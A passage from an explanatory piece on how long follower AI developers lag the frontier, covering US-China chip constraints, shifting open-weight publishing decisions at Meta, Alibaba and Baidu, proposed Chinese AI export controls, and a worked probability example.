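| Followers stop publishing weights | Somewhat later, with fewer open models to learn from | Much later, or only through a paid service |
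| China restricts exports of its models | Little direct change inside China | Possibly later outside China |
| A cheap new method that anyone can copy | Sooner | Sooner |

Epoch AI thinks the gap between American and Chinese companies is unlikely to narrow much in the next two to three years. American companies are building data centres that each cost tens of billions of dollars, while export controls and weaker domestic production limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy. Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, has said that the gap may be widening. In the longer term, smuggled or rented chips could help China, and its own chipmakers could catch up.

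Withholding models might delay followers less now than it would have a few years ago. Lambert argues that distillation is becoming less relevant as models learn more from their own attempts. He thinks open models could still win through a fundamental innovation, such as a hundredfold fall in the cost of training. He considers China the most likely place for such an innovation because its laboratories openly build on each other's work.

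Decisions about publishing weights are hard to forecast because companies keep changing their minds. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg published an essay calling open-source AI "the path forward", but by spring 2026 Meta reportedly planned to keep its next model closed, at least at first. Alibaba has also moved towards closed releases. Baidu, by contrast, abandoned its commitment to closed models, citing DeepSeek as a reason.

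A forecaster can at best give such a change a probability. In the worked example, a 25% chance that followers stop publishing weights lowers the small company's chance for month 24 from 59% to 46% (0.75 × 59% + 0.25 × 7%). The rival's chance would hardly change, so a single lag for "followers" can't represent both.

China's government could also make that decision for its companies. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases. Licensing would be simpler for open-source exports. Models that people have already downloaded would stay available, but officials could delay or block later ones. Users elsewhere might then have to rely on American open-weight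 models, which are almost twice as far behind the frontier as Chinese ones.
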